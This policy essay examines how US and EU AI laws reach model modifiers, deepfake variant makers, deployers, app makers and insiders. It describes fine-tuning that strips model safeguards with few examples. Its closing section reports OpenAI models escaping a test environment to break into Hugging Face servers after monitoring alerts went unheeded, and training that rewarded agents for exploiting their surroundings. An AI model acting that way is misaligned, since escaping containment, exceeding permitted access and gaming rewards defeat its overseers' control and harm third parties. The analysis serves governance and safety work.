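SB 53 would not have required a report, because its definition of catastrophic risk does not cover a shooting by a person. The newer laws on companion chatbots don't seem to solve this problem either. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, find that these laws mainly deal with disclosure, protections for minors, responses to users in crisis and bots that pose as licensed professionals. British Columbia is seeking damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. If it wins, courts could create something like a duty to warn before any legislature does.

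For now, companies set their own standards for reporting users to the police. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, describes two users whom Anthropic voluntarily reported within six weeks, and notes that the company has published no threshold for such reports. One user had said he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. He later told a newspaper he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him.

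A legal duty to report threats would need a carefully set threshold. Suppose a service has 500 million users, of whom 50 are planning an attack. A system that detects 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of everyone else would produce 45 correct warnings and about 5,000 false ones. Human reviewers could remove many of the false ones, but a company facing penalties for failing to report would be tempted to report every warning. A duty limited to specific and credible threats to life would produce fewer false warnings, but it would leave out scams, which are far more common, and it could not cover anyone who plans an attack with an open-weight model on their own computer.

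## Do the laws reach people who modify existing models?

Fine-tuning can remove a chatbot's safeguards or turn a general image generator into a tool for faking pictures of a particular woman. Such changes can be cheap, and they add almost nothing to the computation that frontier laws count.

### How a cheap change alters the risk

A modification can make a model more dangerous by weakening its safeguards or by making it more capable. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews the evidence on both. The studies it cites found that a model keeps most of its abilities when someone undoes its safety training. One group covertly did this to GPT-4 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so keeping the weights private was not a complete defence. Another group found that fine-tuning on harmless data could accidentally weaken the safeguards. These studies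 date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about how well the latest closed models resist such changes.

A 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues estimated how much more training compute a developer would have needed to match the gains from techniques that improve a finished model. Most of the techniques improved the model as much as using more than five times the training compute would have, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

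A technique worth a fivefold increase in training compute would make a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP perform on some tests, though not all, like one trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The larger model would be above California's threshold. But if the technique used 1% of the original compute, the modified model's total would be only 4.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites other ways to get frontier abilities from a model below the threshold, such as reusing parts of existing models.

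Removing safeguards takes far less compute. As mentioned earlier, fewer than 100 examples have been enough. If the model has one trillion weights and each of 100 examples is 500 word-fragments long, the usual rule of thumb gives 3 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of the compute used in the original training. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 recipes would take about as much. Lowering the compute threshold therefore can't solve the problem, because any threshold low enough to cover people who remove safeguards this way would also cover people who fine-tune on recipes.

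### Deepfake variants of image models

Williams and her co-authors found verifiable cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce". They suggest that proving a modification caused the harm is hard, and that journalists tend to report the misuse without asking whether anyone had altered the model. The best evidence concerns image generators, where people publish the modified models openly.

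*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied two websites that host downloadable models, Civitai and Hugging Face. It found 34,439 variants on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", which uploaders use for models that produce pictures of a real, identifiable person. Users had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times between November 2022, when the site opened, and the end of 2024. Uploaders added almost 2,400 more in December 2024 alone.

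Most of the variants are small add-ons to an existing image model. According to online tutorials and uploaders' descriptions, a person can make one from as few as 20 photographs in about 15 minutes on a good consumer graphics card. The researchers also hand-labelled 15,349 of the more popular variants of two open model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. About 2,080 were deepfake models, and 96% of those depicted women. Flux came out in August 2024, and by December, 44% of the Flux add-ons on Civitai were for making deepfakes.

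Some of the targets are not famous. More than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" variants had a tag referring to Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. The researchers found no sign that anyone had agreed to be depicted.

The harm the variants did is harder to measure, because one download might produce thousands of images or none, and the researchers did not run the models, for ethical reasons. About 15% of the celebrity variants had the tag "sexy" and only 0.2% had "nude". Those figures probably understate the sexual use, because Civitai's ban on suggestive pictures of real people gives uploaders a reason to be discreet. The ban applied mainly to the displayed sample images, so a variant could stay up if its samples were decent. The study also left out variants that people share privately.

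### When a modifier becomes a developer

California's SB 1047 would have directly covered some of those who modify existing models. The $10 million test that Hacker and his co-authors criticised was only one of its conditions. The fine-tuning also had to use at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the original model had to be one that the bill covered, according to the text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. At the 2023 estimate of $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, that much fine-tuning would cost about $30 million. The bill would therefore not have covered the company in the earlier example that spent $11 million on medical vocabulary.

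The bill was meant to leave responsibility for smaller changes with the original developer, who had to take reasonable care that derivatives of its model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But read literally, its definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which left out cheaper changes. This may have been a drafting error, since the bill also required developers to test for the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

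SB 53 has no separate test for modifiers. It counts fine-tuning towards a model's training total, but it is less clear whose computing counts when a different company does the fine-tuning. The definition in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass 10^26 FLOP. *More on SB 53*, a critic's blog post from before the bill passed, concludes that a large company can escape the law by licensing someone else's model and customising it.

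A reader of the post disagreed because the total includes "the original training run". If that run counts toward the modifier's total, a student who uses a few examples to fine-tune a model already above 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer and has to publish a report before releasing the result. It seems more likely that the run doesn't count, because the definition refers to what the person has used, but the wording leaves room for argument.

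Another question in the post is whether the original developer would have to publish a new report whenever an outsider substantially modified its model. It probably would not, because the enacted law requires the report when a developer itself releases a new or modified version. If that reading is correct and the critic is right about the definition, nobody has to report an outsider's changes.

Under the EU's AI Act, fine-tuning can create a new model, but the Act does not specify when. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

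For a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A fine-tune that used 1% of the original compute would take 4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/33 of the threshold. To reach it, a modifier would have to train the model on roughly a third as much text as its developer did.

| Test | Line for a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Line for a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
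| SB 1047 (vetoed) | None, because the original is too small | 3 × 10^25 and over $10 million |
| SB 53, on the critic's reading | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| SB 53, on the reader's reading | 6 × 10^25 | Any fine-tuning at all |
| EU guidelines | 1.3 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^25 |
| *For comparison: a fine-tune at 1%* | 4 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^24 |

The European Commission chose a fraction because training on the same data takes more compute on a larger model. It accepts that few modifications may meet the test today, and calls the test "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

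If modifiers cannot learn or estimate the original figure, the guidelines use a third of the legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Oddly, this means someone who used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the 4 × 10^25 model would count as a provider if the original figure was secret, but not if the developer had published it.

For other general-purpose models, the fallback threshold is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A graphics card that does 100 trillion operations a second would need more than ten years to reach it, whereas making a deepfake variant may take 15 minutes.

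The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A regulator might argue that removing safeguards significantly changes a model's systemic risk even if it takes little compute, although the FAQ suggests the Commission disagrees. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, gained its powers on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to providers of general-purpose models, and most modifiers are not providers of such models.

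Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, suggest two tests that don't depend on compute. One compares the model's overall abilities before and after the change, and the other compares its answers to individual questions. Comparing abilities alone could miss a model that has lost its safeguards, because its abilities may be much the same. Comparing answers would work better if the questions included harmful requests.

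Another proposal, by Hacker and Holweg, classifies changes by type. As *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes it, minor fine-tuning would count as insubstantial, while heavier fine-tuning and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) would count as substantial. But as with definitions based on capabilities, modifiers could not easily tell whether the rule applied to them, especially if a change had accidentally weakened the safeguards.

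The EU has a separate rule for high-risk AI systems, which are finished products and not just models. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that a third party who substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider. This rule will help with some business uses, but it doesn't cover a variant that someone posts online for others to download.

### Regulate the modifier or the original developer?

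Williams and her co-authors, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), set out three approaches that governments can combine.

Governments could directly require modifiers to register, test the modified model, restore lost safeguards or report incidents. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the original developer. But modifiers include individuals, academics, start-ups and multinationals, and small ones might stop modifying models or ignore the rules. Some also know too little about the underlying model to test it properly.

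The alternative is to make original developers responsible for limiting dangerous modification. The law could require them to test what their model does after fine-tuning, vet customers who want to fine-tune it, monitor how those customers change it and cut off the ones who break the rules. This would limit the law to a few rich companies, several of which already do some of this. But developers may forbid useful changes to protect themselves, and monitoring customers raises privacy problems. The approach also works badly for open-weight models, because the developer can test a model before release but can't supervise the copies. If the developer is also abroad, as with the Chinese open-weight models, even the testing requirement may be hard to enforce.

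Governments could also publish voluntary guidance or clarify how existing liability law applies to modifiers, without passing new rules. This is the cheapest approach and the least likely to burden harmless projects, but it does little against people who mean harm. They would ignore the guidance, and their victims would have to identify them and show that the modification caused the damage.

Williams and colleagues recommend publishing guidance now and including modification risks in any rules for original developers. They would impose direct duties on a small group of modifiers later, if modified models cause enough harm. This order seems sensible for frontier models, where there is little evidence of harm from modified versions so far, but less satisfying for deepfakes, where there are already tens of thousands of model variants.

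### The harmless projects

Defenders of open-source AI object that broad duties on modifiers would fall mostly on people who do nothing wrong, and the evidence supports them. Hugging Face alone reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, and many of them seem to be modified versions of others. In the sample that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, about 14% of the variants were deepfake models. A duty on everyone who had modified Stable Diffusion or Flux would therefore have covered more than six other variants for each deepfake model. The sample left out rarely used models, so the ratio across all variants could be quite different.

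EU law already partly meets this objection. Its rules apply to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which may exclude many hobbyists. Free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from most of the paperwork, though their providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A modifier who passes the one-third line has to document only the change, unless the model has systemic risk, in which case the modifier takes on the full duties for such models.

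Williams and colleagues suggest a narrower rule for modifiers, which would apply only if the law already covered the original model. The modifier must also have knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or have some other reason to think the modification created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer. These modifiers would have to register and show either that they had not raised the risk too much or that they had dealt with it. Someone who fine-tuned a model on recipes would have no obligations under this rule, even if the fine-tuning used as much compute as removing the safeguards.

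However, this test would probably miss the deepfake variants too. A law that covers only frontier models would exclude Stable Diffusion, Flux and everyone who modifies them. The GovAI test is aimed more at catastrophic risks than at fake nudes, so this limits its use but isn't really a mistake.

A law against deepfakes can define the offence by what a model is for. Williams and colleagues mention a British bill that would make it a crime to optimise an AI model to produce child sexual abuse material, however little computing that takes. The EU has added a ban on AI systems that generate such material, or sexual content depicting people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. It is unclear whether a downloadable variant counts as an "AI system" before someone builds it into a working program.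 The maker of a variant that depicts a real woman may also state no sexual purpose and leave the sexual use to whoever downloads it.

Authorities would still have to find the makers. On Civitai, 2,804 accounts had uploaded celebrity variants, and about half of them had uploaded only one. Together they had received roughly $1,500 in tips, so few of them can be running a business that a regulator could threaten. Hawkins and colleagues would rather have the hosting sites remove the variants and ban the most active uploaders. The most active account had posted 975, just under 3% of the total, so the sites would have to ban many others as well. Removing the variants also wouldn't affect the copies that people had already downloaded.

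## Do the laws reach businesses, app makers and users?

Most people who misuse AI never modify a model. A pupil can make a fake nude of a classmate by uploading her photograph to a website, and an employer can buy software that sorts job applicants. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have written rules for businesses that use AI, for people who build harmful apps and for individuals who use those apps. As of December 2026, several of the most important rules had not taken effect or were on hold.

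### Businesses that use AI to decide about people

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first broad US state law for deployers. It covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's job, schooling, loan, home, insurance or health care. A deployer had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk-management programme and assess each system's effects every year. It also had to tell people it was using the system on them, give reasons for an unfavourable decision, and let them correct wrong data and appeal, to a human reviewer where possible.

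A right to reasons and an appeal could have exposed the error in Arkansas's home-care algorithm sooner and more cheaply than the lawsuit that uncovered it. But the duty of care might not have helped, because it concerned discrimination and a miscalculation isn't necessarily discriminatory. A reviewer who trusted the software could also have repeated its mistake.

The Colorado act never took effect. Legislators first postponed it from February to June 2026, and then a new law, SB 26-189, repealed and replaced it on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The replacement is narrower and applies from 1 January 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). It covers automated tools that materially influence consequential decisions, and its main requirements include meaningful human review. California's rules on automated decisions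 start on the same day but apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law covers, which leaves out many small ones.

How firmly Colorado will enforce the new law is uncertain. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended after Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April over the earlier act. The attorney general kept drafting detailed rules and told businesses he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjusted.

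The EU's AI Act has a similar category of high-risk uses, which includes analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. Public bodies and some private ones, such as lenders that score people's credit, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a system.

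These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* reports that the EU published an amending law nine days before that date. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the vote, says the delay leaves time to finish the technical standards that companies need.

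As of December 2026, no business has to comply with either set of deployer duties. Older discrimination and data protection laws still apply to businesses, and a rejected applicant can sue under those laws if she finds out that software was involved.

### The cost for small firms

Much of the opposition in Colorado concerned small businesses. In June 2024, a month after signing the act, Governor Jared Polis promised changes in a letter with the attorney general and the bill's main sponsor. They wanted to focus the law on developers of high-risk systems rather than on smaller companies that use AI in software they bought.

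The concern is reasonable because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If an annual assessment costs $20,000, a company that hires 2,000 people a year pays $10 per hire, while one that hires four pays $5,000. The 2024 act partly addressed this by exempting deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the risk programme and the annual assessment, provided they did not train the system on their own data. The EU already had lighter rules for small and medium-sized companies, and its amending law extends some of them to slightly larger ones.

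Exempting small employers makes a law more under-inclusive, because an applicant rejected by faulty software is harmed just as much when the employer is small. But if 1,000 small employers buy the same faulty product, requiring each of them to assess it separately is a wasteful way to find the fault.

The narrower law has not satisfied business groups either. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the final rules will appear only shortly before they apply. He asks for at least 12 months to prepare, and says that a promise to be lenient about honest mistakes does not bind the attorney general later. He also complains that Colorado has published no estimate of what its rules would cost. That criticism is fair, and without an estimate nobody can say whether the burden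 on small firms is as heavy as opponents claim.

### The fake nudes at Westfield High School

The fake nudes at Westfield High School in New Jersey came to light in October 2023, after classmates had passed them around in group chats. The AI Incident Database lists neither a developer nor a deployer for the case, but those who might have been responsible are easy to describe: the pupil who made the pictures, any other pupils who shared them, the company or individual that offered the tool, and the messaging services that carried the pictures.

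One of the victims campaigned with her mother for new laws. In April 2025 New Jersey made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to produce or share such deepfakes, and let victims sue. The law closes a gap, because older offences may not have covered fakes. But it applies to the people who make and share the pictures, and a prosecutor would still have to prove who they were.

Much the same thing happened in 2023 in Almendralejo, Spain, where schoolboys used a commercial "nudify" app, which makes clothed people appear naked, on photographs of girls. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* that the girls never used the app. Age checks and warnings for users could therefore have protected them only by stopping the boys.

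### Publishing a fake: the Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, covers people who publish intimate images and platforms that host them. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent, whether the picture is real or fake. The maximum sentence for publishing is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms must also remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims how to complain to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency that enforces the deadline. The agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026.

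The act does not cover someone who makes a fake and shows it to nobody, and it does not ban the apps. Free-speech advocates object to the removal rule because people could misuse it to get lawful material taken down.

The first person convicted under the act was James Strahler, a 38-year-old from Ohio. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that a woman told police she and her mother had received 31 calls and texts in nine days, including threats of sexual assault. Other messages contained AI-generated pictures of her having sex with male relatives. Strahler had also posted fake sexual images of boys from his community. Local police charged him with misdemeanours, but he kept harassing his victims after his release, and the FBI took over the case in June 2025. In September 2026 a court sentenced him to 15 years.

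Strahler's sentence is far above the act's maximum. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child abuse, so the case is weak evidence of how severely courts will punish someone who only publishes a fake. He was also not hard to find, because the women he was stalking could report him. In Westfield, by contrast, the police did not even have the pictures.

### Three tests for app makers

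A prosecutor might be able to find the app even without finding the pupil. Apps are difficult for lawmakers to regulate because a picture editor can be built for abuse or be a general tool that some users abuse. Texas, the EU and Minnesota each distinguish between the two differently.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, depends on intent. Nobody may develop or distribute an AI system with the *sole* intent of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and he must give offenders 60 days to fix a violation. They can be fined up to $200,000 for a violation they can't fix. A company isn't liable merely because someone else used its system in a forbidden way.

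This protects general-purpose tools very well, but it gives the maker of a nudify app an obvious defence. The maker can say the app is also for artists or for adults who upload their own photographs, and a prosecutor would then have to prove this was a pretence. The act takes the same approach to businesses, which may not use AI with the intent to discriminate. Unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent, so a racial disparity like the one ProPublica found in COMPAS would not be enough to establish a violation.

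The EU's new ban, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), covers child sexual abuse material and realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. Providers may not sell a system that generates such material unless it has adequate technical safeguards, and deployers may not use a system to generate it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A pupil who uses an app privately is not a deployer under the Act, so his case is a matter for national criminal law.

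Minnesota's law, in force from 1 August 2026, is the strictest of the three. It bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create a realistic image that adds an intimate body part to a photograph of an identifiable person. Kosseff (2026) explains in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that a company is liable regardless of what it knew or intended, and that the state can seek up to $500,000 for each violation. Victims can also sue.

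If users ask a general image generator for a million fake nudes a year and its filters stop 99.9% of them, 1,000 still get through. In Minnesota, the maximum fine would be $500 million. In Texas, there would be no fine, because the company did not build the generator solely to make fake nudes. In the EU, the outcome would depend on whether blocking 99.9% counts as adequate, and the Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft.

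The generator in this example is realistic. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce thousands of sexualised pictures of real people, including children. Laws like SB 53 probably cover xAI because it trains frontier models, but fake nudes fall far outside their definition of catastrophic risk. A law for app makers applies to xAI in its other role, as the provider of the chatbot.

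| Law | Who is liable | For what | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | Publishers of images; platforms | Publishing or threatening to publish; missing the 48-hour deadline | In force |
| Texas AI act | Developers, distributors and deployers | Building a tool solely for illegal sexual deepfakes; using AI with intent to discriminate | In force |
| EU nudify ban | Providers and deployers | Selling a tool without adequate safeguards; using one for this purpose | In force since 2 December |
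| Minnesota nudify ban | Website operators, developers and others | Letting a user make such an image | On hold during an appeal |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Mainly businesses that use automated tools | Failings in consequential decisions | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| EU high-risk duties | Providers and deployers | Failings in oversight, monitoring and notice | Mostly start on 2 December 2027 |

### What the bans have achieved so far

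xAI sued Minnesota three days before its ban began, arguing that the law violates the constitutional right to free speech. The US Justice Department backed the company, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. A federal judge refused in September to block the law, but on 2 October an appeals court put it on hold. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Some people who dislike nudify apps also dislike the law. Mike Masnick, on the technology blog Techdirt, calls it "ridiculously overbroad" and thinks it clearly unconstitutional. Kosseff expects the appeal to help settle whether a state can punish an AI company that did not know what its user was doing.

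xAI blames the users. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company has begun suing people it accuses of getting around Grok's protections to make sexual images. Police have also arrested several people for making child abuse material with Grok, in some cases after reports from X, the social network that hosts it. So a company that runs its own service can help identify the culprit, but the operator of a site built for nudifying has little reason to.

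The EU has had almost no time to enforce its ban. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that research for the Green group in the European Parliament found nine of the ten most popular nudify sites still online on the afternoon of 2 December. The ten had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The only site that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law. One day and one site are too little to judge the ban by, but operators inside the EU may be the first to give up.

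Some member states are not ready to enforce the ban. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament have raised concerns about Belgium, Austria and Croatia, which lack a proper framework for it. Belgium's parliament has yet to vote on the law that would make its regulator responsible for enforcement. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says the Commission has also asked companies that lead users to the apps (Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta) what they are doing to stop the apps from spreading.

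### What 1,331 incidents involving children show

In an October 2026 study, Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. All but 188 came from the OECD monitor. Two researchers classified each incident by the single failure most directly involved in the harm.

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people designed, deployed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
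| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

The study did not record who the developers and deployers were, so the first row cannot be read as the deployers' share of the blame. The row includes chatbots whose design encourages emotional dependence, such as the Character.AI companion that a 14-year-old used for months before he killed himself. Character.AI had built both the product and the model behind it. The model row can mislead in the opposite direction. At a high school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the pupil. The researchers coded this as a model failure, although the harm was serious mainly because nobody had to check the alarm before the police acted.

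A third of the incidents (447) involved sexualised images or sexual exploitation, but only 100 of those had malicious use as their main failure. Jiao and colleagues conclude that controls on misuse alone would miss most of them. This is less certain because each incident got only one failure code, so a user may have meant harm in a case coded as a company's failure. The two researchers' agreement on failures was 0.67, where 1 is perfect, which is just enough for tentative conclusions. The study does support the claim that testing a model before release would not prevent many of these harms, since they depend on where people put the model and what they let it do.

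### Are rules on use enough?

This evidence partly supports critics of frontier laws. Deliberate misuse makes up a large part of recorded incidents, and faulty decisions by public agencies also recur. Rules for users and deployers fit both kinds of harm, while a compute threshold would miss them. They also leave alone the great majority of developers, whose models are not built for abuse.

Punishment for users usually comes too late to prevent the damage. Strahler's victims had endured months of threats by the time he was sentenced, and copies of a picture may survive any removal order. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, argued for banning the tools because removing content after the harm "is not nearly enough". A long sentence may deter others, though probably not a 14-year-old who has never heard of the law. Deployer duties have less of this problem because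 a business can assess its software and train a reviewer before anyone loses a job or a loan.

Liability also requires an identifiable party, and many recorded malicious incidents have no named provider or deployer. Doubling New Jersey's penalty for deepfakes would not make such cases easier to solve. Deployer rules work better here as well, because employers and welfare agencies are easy to identify.

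Their weakness is the number of parties to supervise. If the average EU visitor went to the ten nudify sites five times in October, more than a million people visited that month. No police force could investigate them all, but a regulator could write to the ten operators, or to Google, Apple and Meta, the three companies that the Commission questioned. Colorado has the same problem with its deployers, because any employer, landlord or lender in the state might use an automated tool. By promising to pursue only the worst violations, the attorney general is partly admitting that he could not check them all.

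How much incomplete enforcement matters depends on the harm. If the state catches one careless employer in 20, the others may become more careful, and a court can order compensation for job applicants who lost out. The same rate of enforcement would do little to protect the public from people trying to build a biological weapon, because one who escaped notice could kill thousands.

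## Do the laws reach dangers inside the AI companies?

Rules on use start to matter once people outside the company can use a model, but some dangers arise earlier, inside the company that built it. Insiders, people with authorised access to a developer's models, weights or systems, can steal or misuse them, or help outsiders steal weights. A company's own AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers without step-by-step instructions, can also do damage while staff are still training or testing them. Only 2% of the incidents in MIT's tracker are classed as happening before deployment, but several serious ones came to light in 2026.

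### The engineer who copied Google's designs

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing confidential files in 2022, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he took thousands of pages, which described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

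The judge threw out the espionage half of that verdict in August because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and each carried up to ten years in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that Ding was sentenced to one year minus a day, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

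Prosecutors didn't need an AI law to convict Ding, and they could presumably bring the same charge against someone who stole a model's weights. But trade-secret law punishes a thief after the theft, and a year in prison may not deter someone with a rich enough buyer.

An employee could also misuse a model without taking anything. Staff at some companies can run models with the safeguards off, which an outsider would need trickery or theft to do. Little public evidence exists on how often employees misuse models this way, and companies have few reasons to publish it. SB 53 requires a large developer's safety plan to cover catastrophic risks from internal use. That would include an employee who used a model to help make a biological weapon, but not one who used it for ordinary fraud.

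### Securing the weights

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Stolen weights are ready to run, whereas a thief would still have needed chips, data and a lot of money to turn the designs Ding took into a model. The LLaMA leak of 2023 showed how quickly weights can spread once someone with permission to download them shares them.

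The text of SB 53 in AGORA requires large developers to describe in their safety plans how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer "by internal or external parties". This wording covers a dishonest engineer, a foreign spy and the two working together. But the provision doesn't set a standard of security, so a company with weak precautions complies if it describes them honestly and follows them.

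Illinois copied the clause. The version of the bill on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* page makes securing model weights part of the safety plan that large developers must have from January 2028. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* dates the duty to January 2027, when the whole act takes effect. January 2028 seems more likely, because the bill contains no separate duty to secure weights.

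The Illinois audits may matter more than the clause. Each year, an outside auditor with no financial stake in the company must check whether the company has followed the act, and the company must show the auditor unredacted documents. An auditor could find that a company had promised to restrict access to its weights and then given hundreds of people access. California has no such check because legislators dropped audits from SB 53.

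Developers do not necessarily have to tell either state about a theft of model weights. Under both laws, unauthorised access to weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Suppose an engineer sells a criminal gang the weights of a model that can take over a hardened network, and the developer finds out the next day. The developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt or the gang's attack caused a catastrophe as the law defines it. By then the warning would be much less useful. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that legislators deliberately limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. This spares companies from reporting every minor breach, but so would a rule that required them to report only stolen weights.

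Anthropic, at least, treats the threat as real. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company decided in April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. SB 53 would not have required any of this unless Anthropic had promised it in its own plan.

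US laboratory rules offer a precedent for regulating the people with access as well as the computers. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI attributed them to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at a US Army laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him. A National Research Council committee that reviewed the science in 2011 found the genetic evidence consistent with a flask of anthrax in Ivins's care, but concluded that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters came from. In 2012 the government nonetheless told laboratories to assess people's suitability before giving them access to the most dangerous agents, and to keep assessing them afterwards. SB 53 has no equivalent for people with access to model weights. Continuing checks would probably be more useful than initial ones, since Ding had worked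 at Google for three years before the thefts began.

### Agents that broke into other organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the environment where the company was testing their hacking ability and broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the models ran code on 41 of the site's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

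OpenAI had received warnings before the break-in. One of its teams noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. In its technical report, OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when the proper tools failed.

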